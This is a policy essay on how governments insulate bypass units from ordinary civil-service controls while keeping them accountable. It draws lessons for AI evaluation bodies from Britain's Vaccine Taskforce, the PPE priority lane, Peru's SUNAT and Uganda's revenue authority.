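# Insulating government AI evaluation bodies from bureaucracy while keeping them accountable

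## How a government unit escapes ordinary controls, and why that matters for testing AI

Most government units work under standing rules on recruitment, pay, procurement, spending approval, disclosure and reporting. These ordinary controls apply to a passport office and a research laboratory alike, and they exist because officials spend public money and hold powers that private citizens lack. Because the controls take time to follow, governments that need to act quickly sometimes set up a bypass unit, which works outside some of these controls. Governments have done this to buy vaccines, collect taxes and build websites, and since 2023 Britain and the United States have done it to test advanced AI models.

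The bodies that run these tests are called evaluation bodies because their main product is an assessment. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, a centre in the Commerce Department, try to find out what a new model can do. They might test whether it would help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, how well its safeguards hold, and whether it could escape its operators' control. They give the results to governments and to the company that built the model. Neither body is a regulator. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published by the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2023, said that the British institute would not be responsible for release decisions or give models a pass or fail mark, and acknowledged that its work would depend on access to companies' systems. Under this arrangement, known as voluntary access,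 testing takes place only if the developer agrees to it, so a company that finds the testers slow can release its model without them.

Suppose a company offers such a body a new model ten days before release. The body needs people who can design the tests, computers to run them on, and perhaps an outside contractor who knows virology. Under the ordinary controls it could not obtain any of these in time. British departments took 100 calendar days on average to fill a post, from the advertisement to the end of basic checks, according to the National Audit Office's *Civil service workforce* (2023). In the five departments that could supply figures, security vetting added 59 days for the middle level of clearance and 171 for the highest, so an engineer who needed the highest might start about nine months after the advertisement. American agencies took 101 days in fiscal 2024, and the Office of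 Personnel Management, which makes the federal hiring rules, set a target of 80 in its *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals*.

British hiring may have sped up since. In a written answer to Parliament, *Civil Servants*, the minister Gould (2024) gave departmental medians of 25 to 69 days for posts below the senior civil service. Medians are less affected by the slowest cases, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, but even 25 days is too long for the company with ten days to spare. A body that already has its staff does not face this wait with every model, but it does whenever the models change enough to require an expert it lacks.

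### The ordinary controls, one by one

Recruitment rules stop ministers and managers from giving jobs to their friends. In Britain the Civil Service Commission polices them, and its annual report for 2024 to 2025 gives its purpose as assuring the public that appointments "are made on merit". Civil Service World's *Which departments need to improve their recruitment practices?* reported 234 breaches in 2024-25, of which 99 were serious, although much of the rise from 71 the year before came from a more thorough audit. One common breach was judging candidates on criteria other than the advertised ones. American agencies must also advertise their vacancies and apply government-wide eligibility rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service*.

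British departments can make some appointments "by exception", without the usual competition, so a unit that wants to hire fast does not always have to leave the ordinary hiring system. Requests for these exceptions can involve a wait, and since August 2026 the Civil Service Commission (2026) has published monthly figures on how long it takes to process them.

Pay scales stop managers from rewarding favourites. They are also meant to stop departments from bidding against each other for the same people, but they do this poorly. The National Audit Office found that median pay for digital specialists at Grade 6, a senior grade just below the top tier, ranged from £60,400 in one department to £73,500 in another. Leading AI companies pay experienced engineers several times either figure. Pay scales hamper a unit more by deterring candidates from applying than by causing delays, though a unit that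 asks for permission to pay more will also have to wait for it.

Procurement rules require officials to let suppliers compete, which makes it harder to overpay or to steer a contract to a friend, but they can also delay projects. In 1997 the state of São Paulo opened Poupatempo ("timesaver"), a chain of one-stop shops where citizens could get identity cards, driving licences and other documents. Prado and Chasin (2011), in *How Innovative Was the Poupatempo Experience in Brazil?*, interviewed the officials who built it. The officials recalled that public bidding for an architect could easily have taken six months if the project had sat in the governor's office. They put it in a state-owned data-processing company instead, which could hire one within a day. These officials had a stake in the project, and their recollections don't show whether the architect hired in a day cost more.

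Spending approval lets a finance ministry, and ultimately a legislature, refuse a project before the money is spent. A project that misses the annual budget round can be delayed by a year. São Paulo's budget largely repeated the previous year's, so any new item had to take money from an old one. The governor's office got around this by presenting Poupatempo as a temporary project eligible for exceptional funds.

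Freedom of information laws let outsiders obtain documents that officials would rather keep private. British officials have 20 working days to answer a request. These laws don't delay decisions at the outset, but answering requests takes staff time. A developer may also share less about an unreleased model if it fears a journalist could obtain the file. The laws usually exempt trade secrets, so how justified that fear is depends on what the exemptions cover.

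Audit also comes afterwards. The National Audit Office, whose head is an officer of the House of Commons, checks the accounts of British public bodies and examines whether they got value for money. The prospect of an audit discourages waste and fraud, but the bodies must keep proper records.

The last control is the reporting line, which runs from the head of a unit through senior officials to a minister who answers to the legislature. It prevents a unit from committing the government to something that nobody in office has agreed to. Every official along the line may want to read, amend or delay a document, so units in a hurry try to shorten the line to a single step.

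Most of the delay comes from controls that require permission in advance: recruitment, procurement, spending approval and a long reporting line. Audit and disclosure barely slow a unit down, so the need for speed is a weak reason to exempt it from them.

### Insulation from routine and insulation from politics

Insulation protects a technical body from interference, which can come from administrative routine (the personnel office, the procurement team) or from politicians who want a particular result. A unit can have either protection without the other, but people who ask for "independence" often don't say from what.

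| | Open to political direction | Protected from political direction |
|---|---|---|
| **Bound by administrative routine** | An ordinary team in a ministry | A statistics office with ordinary civil servants on its staff, whose figures ministers cannot alter |
| **Free of much administrative routine** | A unit that reports straight to a prime minister or governor, such as Poupatempo | The National Audit Office, independent of both the government and the civil service |

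Poupatempo belongs in the lower left. Being part of a state company freed it from the bidding rules, but the governor's office still decided where and when it grew, and Prado and Chasin note that many new units opened shortly before state elections. That may be harmless for one-stop shops. It is more worrying in a body that assesses AI, because a prime minister who can get an engineer hired in a week can also ask the body to hold back an awkward finding until after a summit. A unit has a statutory footing when an act of the legislature sets out its existence, duties or powers. This guards against some of that interference, because a minister alone cannot remove it, but it does not by itself make hiring faster.

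### What accountability requires

A unit with both kinds of insulation could do as it liked, so its accountability matters. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability in a way that can be checked, and more narrowly than the everyday use of the word, which often means little more than good conduct. Under this definition, an actor, such as an agency or its head, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

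Scholars disagree about that last element, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise an actor is merely volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they need not come from the forum itself. Auditors, for example, can usually expose waste but cannot order anyone to stop it. Parliament has to press the minister, who then presses the head of the agency.

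Under this definition, transparency is not the same as accountability. Open files help a forum do its work, but no one has to read them or answer for what they contain. Consultation does not count either, because it happens before a decision, while accountability concerns decisions already made. An evaluation body could publish every test it runs and still be unaccountable if no one had the standing to question its director about the tests it chose not to run. It could also keep dangerous results secret and be accountable if a committee with security clearance could see them, demand reasons and press for a change of leadership.

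### Going round an institution instead of reforming it

Prado and Trebilcock (2018) developed a theory of arrangements like Poupatempo in *Institutional Bypasses*. The name comes from heart bypass surgery, in which a surgeon grafts a new vessel around a blocked artery and leaves the artery in place. Prado (2021), in *Bypasses institucionais no Brasil*, lists six features of an institutional bypass. It keeps the dominant institution in place, offers another route to the same function, and differs from the old institution in at least one way that addresses a perceived fault. It also has separate governance, operates in the same jurisdiction, and stays within the law.

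For example, the old identity card offices in São Paulo moved paper fingerprint files around the city by hand, and a card took up to 60 days. Poupatempo's team put a scanner in its first unit and left the old offices as they were. Cards eventually took five days. The team did not need the old offices to agree to change. This makes a bypass politically attractive, because the people who profit from a bad system are usually well placed to block its reform. Police officials who made money from identity cards still objected, and the governor removed or transferred them. He could not transfer the Federal Police, who declined to issue passports at Poupatempo.

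A bypass that disappoints can close without much disruption, because the old institution never stopped working. If the bypass succeeds, it may push the old institution to improve or merge with it, as Jedidiah Kroncke observed in a 2019 *Jotwell* review of the book. It may also replace the old institution, as Poupatempo did with identity cards. Prado and Trebilcock (2020), in *Reactions to Kevin Davis*, warn that a bypass can then decay for lack of competition, until reformers need "a bypass of the bypass". Poupatempo's costs suggest this kind of decline. Between 2002 and 2012 its budget grew by 709% while its number of users grew by 85%, partly because it spread to smaller towns, where a unit cost as much to run but served fewer people.

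Rio de Janeiro's Pacifying Police Units fared worse. The state created them in 2008 to replace the regular force's violent methods in poor neighbourhoods, and had 30 units by 2014. They drifted back towards those methods, and by 2017, after a fiscal crisis, they appeared to have collapsed. Prado considers a bypass successful if it overcomes the initial resistance to change, even briefly. That seems a reasonable standard for a reform whose effects can outlast it, but less reasonable for a body that tests AI models, which is useful only while it can keep testing new models.

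The theory also fits such a body imperfectly in another way. The British and American bodies bypass their own governments' hiring and purchasing systems, as there was no failing public tester of AI to bypass. A bypass in the strict sense also gives citizens a choice, so its designers can judge it by whether people use it. Citizens don't make that choice with an evaluation body. Only the company being tested can go elsewhere, and its reasons for leaving may have nothing to do with the quality of the work.

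### Capture and patrons

This dependence can lead to capture, in which a public body's decisions shift steadily towards the interests of those it buys from, oversees or depends on. Even without bribery, testers who need a company's goodwill to see its next model may soften a criticism or drop a test that the company dislikes. Staff exchanges can have the same effect. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned from the start to explore secondments from AI companies, which would bring in knowledge that the civil service lacks, but also staff who expect to return to those companies.

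Bypasses carry this kind of risk even without such dependence. The legal scholar Bellantuono, reviewing the book in 2019, highlighted its category of "bad" bypasses, which shift resources to interest groups and leave society no better off. Prado and Trebilcock (2020), in *Reactions to Amy Cohen*, concede that a group may promote a bypass as just a better method when the real disagreement is about the institution's purpose. They think the idea works best where people already agree on the goal.

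A patron is the politician or senior official whose personal backing gives a unit its exemptions, money and access. Poupatempo's patron was Mario Covas, who took office as governor in 1995 with a promise to improve public services. His backing overcame opponents inside the state bureaucracy, but the institutional arrangement that freed the project from bidding rules also kept it out of the formal budget, so its funding was not guaranteed from year to year. Prado and Chasin suspected that the project had stayed strong largely because one party had held the governorship throughout, and that a rival party might not want to run a project its opponents had made popular. Britain's evaluation body, the AI Security Institute, also has a patron's support. The institute says it was designed "like a startup in the government", and its website lists "Backing from No. 10", the prime minister's office,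 among its resources, along with £66 million a year and priority access to public computing power.

Four questions help to compare bypass units as different as a vaccine buyer and a tester of AI models:

- What did the unit gain in speed? The answer needs a fair comparison. Davis (2020), in *Two Types of Experimentation*, points out that a bypass may look good because the old institution beside it still handles the hard cases.
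- Who gained influence over its decisions? Suppliers, companies under test and politicians can all use an opening that the ordinary controls would have closed.
- Who protected the unit, and did that protection rest on a law, a budget line or one person's word?
- What happened when that person left? The unit may have lost its money, its exemptions or its access to decision-makers, and it can lose any of these while keeping its name and its staff.

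## Britain's Vaccine Taskforce and its priority lane for protective equipment, 2020

In the spring of 2020, the British government set up two ways to bypass its usual procedures during the Covid-19 emergency, within weeks of each other. The Vaccine Taskforce ordered vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. The priority lane handled offers of personal protective equipment referred by ministers, members of Parliament or senior officials. Ministers have since used the Taskforce as a template for other programmes, but the High Court ruled in 2022 that the priority lane was unlawful.

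### How the Taskforce bought vaccines

Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, created the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 inside the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. In May, Prime Minister Boris Johnson appointed Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, to chair it for six months without pay. In her witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Bingham recalled that he gave her three objectives: to secure vaccines for the UK, see that other countries got a fair share, and make the UK more resilient in a future pandemic.

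Bingham told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in January 2025 that before accepting the job she had demanded a direct line to Johnson, because the business and health departments were in tension and she expected ministers and officials to interfere. She also wanted the Taskforce to sit in the business department, since its job was mainly to negotiate with manufacturers. She called the line to the prime minister "worth its weight in gold". It insulated her from other politicians but left her dependent on Johnson's support.

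The government changed two of its usual spending controls for Bingham. The Taskforce had a ring-fenced budget, and a single panel of ministers from several departments approved its purchases, according to its end-of-year report (UK Vaccine Taskforce, 2020). The Taskforce recommended deals, the panel decided on them, and civil servants in the business department handled the day-to-day purchasing. Sir Richard Sykes, a former head of the drug company Glaxo Wellcome whom Bingham had asked to review her strategy, thought it "inconceivable" that the Taskforce could have secured its vaccines without these arrangements.

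Other controls stayed in place. Bingham could not commit public money herself, and the ministers on the panel could turn her down. Because the Taskforce was part of a department, its most senior official answered to Parliament, as accounting officer, for the Taskforce's spending, and the National Audit Office could audit it. Bingham's team seems to have saved time mainly by taking every deal to the same small group of ministers.

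The Taskforce took about three months to reach its first contract and eight to see the first vaccinations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early April 2020 | Vallance sets up the Taskforce |
| 6 May 2020 | Johnson gives Bingham her objectives |
| 4 June 2020 | Clive Dix becomes deputy chair, responsible for selecting vaccines |
| July 2020 | The Taskforce announces its first supply agreement, with Pfizer and BioNTech |
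| Early December 2020 | The health service gives the first Pfizer doses, after the medicines regulator authorises the vaccine |
| December 2020 | The Taskforce has agreements for seven vaccines and 357 million doses; Bingham's term ends and Dix replaces her |
| April 2021 | Dix leaves |
| September 2022 | The Taskforce closes |

Vaccines typically take up to ten years to reach the market, and in May 2020 nobody knew which designs would work against Covid-19. The Taskforce therefore looked for candidates that could enter clinical trials that year, be manufactured in large quantities, and might win regulatory approval quickly. It spread its orders over four types of vaccine, two of them new and advancing fast through trials, and two slower but with a long safety record. It also considered delivery dates, ordering 40 million doses from Pfizer and only 7 million from Moderna, whose similar vaccine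 was likely to arrive up to four months later.

Most of the seven vaccines required two doses, so the full 357 million would have covered about 190 million people, in a country of about 67 million. The Taskforce over-ordered on purpose because it expected some candidates to fail. Its report estimated that the pandemic was costing the British economy £20.8 billion a month. Vaccination could not have recovered all of that at once, but with losses that large, the Taskforce worried more about a late vaccine than a wasted order. The government also made up to £548 million available to COVAX, an international scheme that supplied vaccines to poorer countries.

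Much of what the Taskforce ordered turned out to be insurance. The UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023) reports that by the time the Taskforce closed, people in the UK had received over 150 million doses of the Oxford-AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. A fourth vaccine, Novavax, entered use only in the month the Taskforce closed, and those from Janssen, Sanofi-GSK and Valneva had not entered use by then. Novavax and these three vaccines made up 210 million of the 357 million doses on order in December 2020. The government did not necessarily lose the full price of those doses, since buyers can sometimes cancel.

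The Taskforce met its first objective, and Britain was the first country to order and start using the Pfizer vaccine. There is less evidence on the third objective. The government's review considered preparedness only as it applied to the original pandemic response, and most of the praise for the Taskforce's wider work comes from the Taskforce's own report. In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, Hallett, a more independent judge, called the development, manufacture and distribution of vaccines one of the pandemic's success stories. Scientists, drug companies and the health service also contributed to that effort, so the Taskforce can claim only part of the credit.

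### Criticism of the Taskforce, and what became of it

Critics objected to the way Bingham got the job. She acknowledged in her witness statement that there had been no formal open selection process. She had been at university with Johnson, and her mother's first cousin was married to his sister, though she said she would not describe their relationship as very close. Her deputy, Dix, also came through personal contacts. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he had offered Bingham his help on 6 May, the day Johnson briefed her. He had known her for over 15 years, and she had backed him to lead two biotechnology companies.

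These appointments can be defended on the grounds that Bingham's post was temporary, unpaid and advisory, and that an open competition would have taken much of the time available. Both appointees also had relevant experience. Bingham invested professionally in the industry, and Dix had worked on all aspects of drug discovery and development.

The same experience created a risk of capture, because people with careers in biotechnology were recommending which biotechnology companies the government should pay. The ministerial panel gave some protection, but ministers could not easily tell whether a financial interest had influenced an expert's technical advice. Requiring members to declare their interests and stand aside from certain decisions addresses this risk more directly and takes little time.

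Newspapers also criticised the Taskforce's spending on communications advisers. Sykes defended the campaign as professional, though Bingham herself had chosen him as a reviewer. One measurable result was sign-ups to a national registry of people willing to join vaccine trials, which the campaign promoted. The registry had over 360,000 names by December 2020.

Bingham left on schedule at the end of 2020. Dix then led the Taskforce until April 2021, and it continued for another 17 months. In October 2022 the UK Health Security Agency took over vaccine supply as a permanent function. The Office for Life Sciences, a joint unit of the health and science departments, took over the work on domestic manufacturing.

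Opinions differ on how much survived the move. The government emphasises that vaccine supply became permanent, while LSE's *Mission Possible* (2023) describes the Taskforce approach as having been "dismantled for vaccines". Both could be accurate, because the agency inherited a duty to supply vaccines, which does not include having a chair with direct access to the prime minister. Many of the Taskforce's staff were industry secondees, contractors or military personnel, and so had other careers to return to.

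Johnson also left office in September 2022, the month the Taskforce closed, but the timing does not show that it closed because it lost his support. The emergency had eased by then, and the science department described the Taskforce to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry as a temporary unit. The government later used the model for programmes on cancer, obesity, mental health and addiction, and in 2023 for the AI taskforce that became the AI Security Institute.

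### How an offer of protective equipment got priority

The PPE buyers started from a worse position. The health service in England normally bought supplies through a state-owned company, Supply Chain Coordination Ltd, which dealt with manufacturers through subcontractors. When PPE ran short worldwide in early 2020, this arrangement could not keep up. In March the health department set up the PPE Cell, a new group of several hundred officials, to buy alongside the company. According to *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026), the official leading the buying team was told on his first day, 21 March, to buy as much PPE as possible because people were dying.

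Two days later, Cabinet Office officials warned the health department not to appeal to the public for protective equipment until it had a system for sorting the replies. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, decided that the need for more offers outweighed the strain of handling them, and he issued the appeal on 10 April. Around 15,000 suppliers made some 25,000 offers in about 15 weeks. Officials at first tracked the offers on one spreadsheet, which grew to about 1.4 million pieces of information.

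Some companies and individuals offered equipment through people they knew in government instead of using the online form. The ministers, MPs and officials who passed these offers on, known as referrers, then kept asking what had happened to them. In March Emily Lawson, an executive at NHS England, decided to send the most promising of these offers to a separate mailbox. The team handling it was at first called the High Priority and VIP Assessment Team. The arrangement, which many people still call the VIP lane, operated until May.

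One purpose of the priority lane was to stop referrers from disrupting everyone else's work. The PPE Cell already bypassed the normal supply company, and within weeks officials had built the lane as a way around the PPE Cell.

An ordinary supplier filled in the form and waited for a reply. When a referrer sent the offer, the priority team assessed it against less demanding criteria and tried to contact the supplier within 24 hours. The team also gave the supplier a caseworker, who could explain what was missing from an incomplete offer. After this sorting, both kinds of offer went through the same technical checks, financial checks and final approval, and ministers did not decide who got contracts.

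The head start still mattered because prices were changing so fast that officials generally stopped treating an offer as credible after two weeks. Many ordinary offers were still in the queue by then.

Officials assumed that an offer from a minister's office was likely to be sound, but nearly two-thirds of the referrers who gave evidence on the point had not checked the supplier. More than half had asked for updates, which helped their suppliers' offers progress. Max Cairnduff, who led the priority team in April and May, suggested giving a referred offer some extra weight when two offers were otherwise equal, but technical staff rejected the idea. Cairnduff told the inquiry that he had been wrong and had lost perspective while "buried in an ocean of cases".

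Meller Designs, a fashion company, won seven contracts worth about £164 million after its owner, David Meller, approached the cabinet minister Michael Gove. Meller was a friend of Gove's and had given £3,250 to his 2016 campaign for the Conservative leadership. In March 2020 Meller emailed Gove's office, emailed again when he heard nothing, and then spoke to Gove, who asked his team to make sure that officials followed up the offers. Officials noted in their documents that Meller had "Michael Gove's ear", though the connection should have been irrelevant. Gove told the inquiry that he had no influence on the awards, and Hallett found no evidence of corruption in any final decision.

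### What the priority lane bought

The health department awarded 374 PPE contracts worth £8.6 billion. The priority lane accounted for fewer than a third of the contracts but almost half the money.

| | Priority lane | Ordinary route |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers that offered PPE | 430 | 15,194 |
| Suppliers that won contracts | 54 (13%) | 160 (1%) |
| Contracts | 117 | 257 |
| Value | £4.2 billion | £4.4 billion |
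| Contracts made directly with a manufacturer | 11% | 28% |
| Contracts with a quality fault after all checks | 21 | 19 |

A supplier in the priority lane was about twelve times as likely to win a contract as one outside it (Hallett gives 13, apparently from rounded percentages). This alone does not prove favouritism, because more of the lane's offers should have succeeded if referrers passed on better ones. The officials who ran the lane made this argument to the inquiry, and they were right that the offers were larger. The average priority contract was worth about £36 million, against £17 million for the rest.

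The evidence that the priority lane's offers were also better is weak. More of the priority suppliers were intermediaries, who add their own profit to the price, and the average price of each type of PPE was higher in the priority lane. About 18% of priority contracts had a lasting quality fault, compared with 7% of other contracts.

The price data don't account for differences in specification or delivery speed, and the lane may have bought earlier, when the market was at its worst. Its contracts were also larger, so each had more chance of a fault. Per billion pounds spent, there were five faulty contracts in the lane and just over four outside it. The data don't clearly show that the lane bought much worse equipment for the money, but they don't support the belief that justified the lane, that a referral was a sign of quality.

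The lane also took staff away from other offers. At its height, 38 of the PPE Cell's 508 officials, or 7%, worked on it, handling fewer than 3% of the suppliers. These officials were among the more experienced buyers, and according to an internal update in April 2020, the lane's VIP cases were holding up more viable offers from large manufacturers.

In 2022 the High Court ruled, in a case brought by the campaign group Good Law Project and another claimant, that the priority lane was unlawful because it breached the duty to treat offers equally. That duty requires a public buyer to judge offers on their merits, such as price, quality and speed of delivery. Emergency rules allow the government to award contracts without competition, and the health department did so for all of its roughly 400 contracts for protective equipment. But the urgency did not justify giving suppliers priority because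 of whom they knew.

Hallett also considered the lane inherently biased towards people with government connections, although nobody had intended this. The politicians and advisers who first knew about it were mostly attached to the governing party. Of the 36 people who referred successful offers, 15 had Conservative connections and none had a connection to another party. Labour and Liberal Democrat MPs also referred suppliers. Rachel Reeves, then an opposition spokeswoman, sent about 20 to Gove, and officials examined and rejected them all.

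Hancock defended the system at the inquiry in March 2025, calling the criticism "wholly naive" about the circumstances, according to The Independent's *Criticism of PPE contract system ‘wholly naive’, Hancock tells Covid inquiry*. He also warned that this line of questioning could affect the response to future crises. He has a point that buyers in March 2020 had to choose between paying inflated prices and going without, and Hallett accepts this. But no witness told her they would set up such a lane again, and her expert on emergency procurement could find no other country that had one.

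PPE Medpro, a company linked to the Conservative peer Michelle Mone and her husband, Douglas Barrowman, won contracts worth more than £200 million after a referral through the priority lane. The National Crime Agency was still investigating suspected offences when Hallett's report came out in July 2026, according to Courthouse News' *UK entered pandemic unprepared and wasted billions, Covid inquiry finds*. Mone and Barrowman deny wrongdoing. Hallett has withheld a chapter on the company until any criminal proceedings end.

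Most of the wasted PPE must have come from outside the priority lane, though people often blame the lane for it. The health department classified 3.86 billion items as unfit to send to the front line and considered £2.6 billion "at risk". In total, the UK government wrote off £9.9 billion of unused PPE. The priority lane would account for less than half of that sum even if everything bought through it had been useless. Much of the rest came from over-buying, because officials did not know how much PPE hospitals already had and initially assumed they had none. Hallett thought that too much PPE was better than too little. The Taskforce took the same view of vaccines, but it chose its surplus deliberately, whereas the PPE buyers did not know how large theirs was.

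### Why the results differed

Connections helped decide who ran the Vaccine Taskforce as well as which PPE suppliers got attention. Johnson appointed Bingham without a competition, and her deputy was an old business contact. Once in place, however, her expert team surveyed the vaccines in development around the world and investigated the candidates before recommending any. The priority team also had experienced buyers, but they spent their time on a list that politicians and officials had drawn up, mostly without checking the suppliers.

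Another PPE programme shows that expert selection could also work for masks and aprons. UK Make, which Lord Deighton led from April 2020, looked for British manufacturers with suitable machinery, such as plastic bag makers that could switch to aprons, and approached them directly. Each team specialised in one type of product and guided manufacturers through the whole approval process. The first aprons arrived 25 days after the team formed. By December, British factories could meet 70% of expected demand for PPE, although they could not make gloves. The whole PPE Cell adopted Deighton's structure in July, after the worst of the shortage was over.

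The number of decisions may matter even more than who made them. The Taskforce made agreements for seven vaccines in its first eight months. The PPE buyers awarded 374 contracts, mostly within about 100 days, after sorting offers from more than 15,000 suppliers. The ordinary controls on spending still applied. An accounting officer had to approve each purchase, and the Treasury asked the department to try not to pay more than 25% above the average price.

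But only three accounting officers handled these approvals. They dealt with an average of four offers a day and sometimes eleven, and each offer could come with a dozen complicated documents. The Treasury often had too little time to examine requests before the department spent the money. In December 2020 and January 2021 it refused retrospective approval for £13 billion of PPE spending, which made the spending irregular in the department's accounts but could not undo the purchases. By contrast, the ministers on the vaccine panel had seven sets of agreements to consider and could reject purchases in advance.

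This suggests that a bypass unit can keep an approval step without losing much speed if it makes few decisions. The PPE buyers could not have managed with only seven contracts, but the government made their task harder than necessary. Sir Gareth Rhys Williams, the government's chief commercial officer, suspected that the public appeal for PPE had yielded little. In the search for ventilators, Johnson called about 60 leading manufacturers to a meeting, which officials considered a useful way to find suppliers. A public appeal the same day brought in some 700 offers within days, of which officials thought 40 were worth following up.

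The law required public buyers to publish a notice within 30 days of awarding a contract, but the health department missed this deadline for 504 of 535 PPE contracts. Officials blamed staff shortages and poor software. The delays damaged accountability because journalists and MPs could not see who was getting the money. They also fed suspicions of corruption that Hallett found no evidence to support.

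Late publication of notices probably does not explain the waste. Scotland's health procurement body published 80% of its notices late too, yet Scotland spent £446 million on PPE and wrote off only about £8 million of healthcare equipment. Hallett cautions against direct comparisons between the four nations, and Scotland has about a tenth of England's population, but the gap in write-offs is too large for late publication to be the main cause. Scotland's buyers already had close relationships with suppliers, and they had no priority lane.

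The vaccines also needed authorisation from the medicines regulator, which neither Bingham nor Johnson controlled. The regulator had to examine the trial results before anyone could receive a vaccine, so a bad choice by the Taskforce would have cost money without putting a faulty product into use. PPE buyers, by contrast, usually could not check quality until the goods reached Britain, and the health department did not finish resolving doubts about its stock until June 2023.

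Sir Nigel Boardman, whom the government appointed to review its pandemic purchasing, thought that better contingency plans before 2020 could have reduced some of the problems (Boardman, *Boardman Review of Government COVID 19 Procurement final report*). One closing statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in 2025 was more critical. It argued that recognised methods for fast emergency buying already existed, such as lists of approved suppliers, and that no witness had convincingly explained why the government had not used them. If so, the buyers had a third option besides slow ordinary procurement and a lane for people with contacts.

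Two cases are too few to show which of these explanations matters most. The Taskforce had expert selectors, few decisions to make and an outside regulator, so its record does not show how it would have done with only one of them. The markets were also very different. Few companies had promising vaccines, and most were well known or already in clinical trials, whereas almost anyone could claim to have masks to sell. Economists have studied discretion in procurement across many thousands of purchases, and their work is a better guide to how often it improves results.

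Other governments also got vaccines quickly by other routes. Britain stayed out of the European Union's joint purchasing scheme because joining would have given it no say in the choice of vaccines or the main contract terms, and would have barred it from negotiating with suppliers on its own at the same time. EU countries still began vaccinating before the end of December 2020, a few weeks after Britain. The United States, which ran its programme through its health and defence departments, ordered the Pfizer vaccine in the same month as the Taskforce.

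## Tax agencies taken out of the civil service in Peru and Uganda

The Vaccine Taskforce closed after less than two and a half years, so it shows little about how a bypass unit fares over decades. Tax agencies have a longer record. Since the late 1980s, many governments in Latin America and Africa have moved tax collection from the finance ministry to a semi-autonomous revenue authority, an agency with its own budget and staffing rules. It can pay more than the civil service and dismiss people more easily. In theory, it can also refuse a minister who wants a friend's tax bill reduced.

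A tax agency's results are unusually easy to measure, because governments publish how much tax they collect each year, and economists can divide that by national income (GDP) to compare years and countries. The ratio also depends on ministers and legislatures, who decide what to tax and whom to exempt, so even an honest and skilled agency will collect little under a law full of loopholes.

### Peru's SUNAT

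Peru's tax revenue fell from 15.6% of GDP in 1980 to 4.9% in the first half of 1990, according to *Desarrollo institucional de SUNAT* (Durand, 2002). In 1988 Alan García's government created SUNAT, the national tax superintendency, with formal autonomy and a right to 2% of the tax it collected, but little improved. The old tax directorate kept operating alongside it, and its managers did not dare confront the union or the corrupt networks among the staff.

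Alberto Fujimori became president in 1990, and in February 1991 Manuel Estela, an economist from the central bank, took over SUNAT. Estela had made the reform conditional on private-sector salaries, mass dismissals, and access to the president without going through the finance ministry. The World Bank's *Strengthening Peru's tax agency* (2001) describes the exemptions that followed. SUNAT hired under private-sector labour law instead of the civil service rules. The president appointed its head, who reported directly to him on important matters. The 2% share went into SUNAT's accounts automatically, so the treasury could not withhold it.

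Estela's team made every employee choose between a paid exit and an exam, which consisted of a psychological assessment, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and interviews. Of 3,025 employees, 991 remained. Most of the others took the paid exit. The World Bank counts 430 who failed the exam, while Durand counts 136. SUNAT then recruited about 1,000 new people through Peru's elite universities. Average monthly pay rose from $50 to $1,000 by the World Bank's figures, or from $65 to $635 by Durand's, almost a tenfold increase. The new pay policy included a provision to keep salaries competitive with the private sector.

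The union responded by striking and occupying offices. Protesters once trapped the reform team in a room, and police got the team out after a desperate call to Fujimori. He was free to back the reformers because he had won the election without an established party, so few supporters expected jobs from him, and he owed little to business donors or unions. SUNAT hired more than 97% of its staff on merit.

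In the World Bank's series, Peru's tax revenue rose from 9% of GDP in 1988 to 13% by 1997. This was a large gain, although revenue was still below the 14% collected in 1978. It cannot all be credited to SUNAT, because the government cut income tax rates, abolished exemptions and introduced a value added tax at the same time. The government also ended the hyperinflation of the late 1980s, which had eroded the value of taxes between when people owed them and when they paid.

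The main accounts of the reform come from people close to it. Durand joined Estela's team in 1992, and the World Bank drew partly on a paper by Estela. *Charismatic State Building* (Cuvi 2025) used 20 interviews and about 150 documents to re-examine the case. It concluded that pay and vetting mattered less than Estela himself, who persuaded a demoralised staff that they were helping to save the country. Many of the interviewees had taken part in the reform, and people tend to remember such episodes as heroic. But if Cuvi is right, another government could copy SUNAT's pay scales and exemptions without getting the same result.

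Fujimori's interest waned from 1995. SUNAT lost influence over tax policy, and new exemptions and amnesties made tax harder to collect. Several well-publicised cases of political persecution relied on confidential tax information, and many Peruvians came to believe that political operatives had infiltrated the agency. Durand describes a gradual reversal during Fujimori's second term, which had reached SUNAT's management by the end of the term. Guaranteed funding and a direct line to the president did not prevent this. The direct line had protected the team from the finance ministry in 1991, but it did not protect the agency from the president's own circle.

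The decline was only partial. After Fujimori fell in 2000, an interim government relaunched the reform, and in 2002 SUNAT absorbed the customs service. Durand judged SUNAT more efficient and better regarded than the tax office of the 1980s, but still at risk of declining again.

### The Uganda Revenue Authority

Uganda's government set up the Uganda Revenue Authority (URA) in September 1991, after its finance minister discussed the idea with his Ghanaian counterpart. The agency was free to decide its own structure, staffing, salaries, procurement and budget, according to New Vision's *URA anniversary*. It paid well above civil service rates and at first gave its senior posts to experienced foreigners, who were supposed to train Ugandans to replace them. A board was meant to shield the URA from political interference, but the finance minister appointed its members.

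*The politics of taxation in Uganda* (Hickey, 2023) uses about 50 interviews and the available revenue figures to track how Uganda's tax agency fared. The early results resembled Peru's. President Yoweri Museveni supported both the agency and the tax reforms it had to carry out. When traders went on strike against the new value added tax in 1996, he campaigned in the media, insisting that the tax would stay.

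By 2000 the URA's pay premium over the rest of the civil service had almost disappeared, and skilled staff left. Museveni called the agency "a den of thieves" in 1999. In 2002 a commission of inquiry questioned revenue officers who had not declared expensive houses, cars and land (Olupot 2002, *URA staff riches shock Ssebutinde*). Two of the commission's three members later disowned its report, according to Sunday Monitor's *URA Probe Cost Shs 1 Billion*, so the report is weak evidence of how widespread the corruption was.

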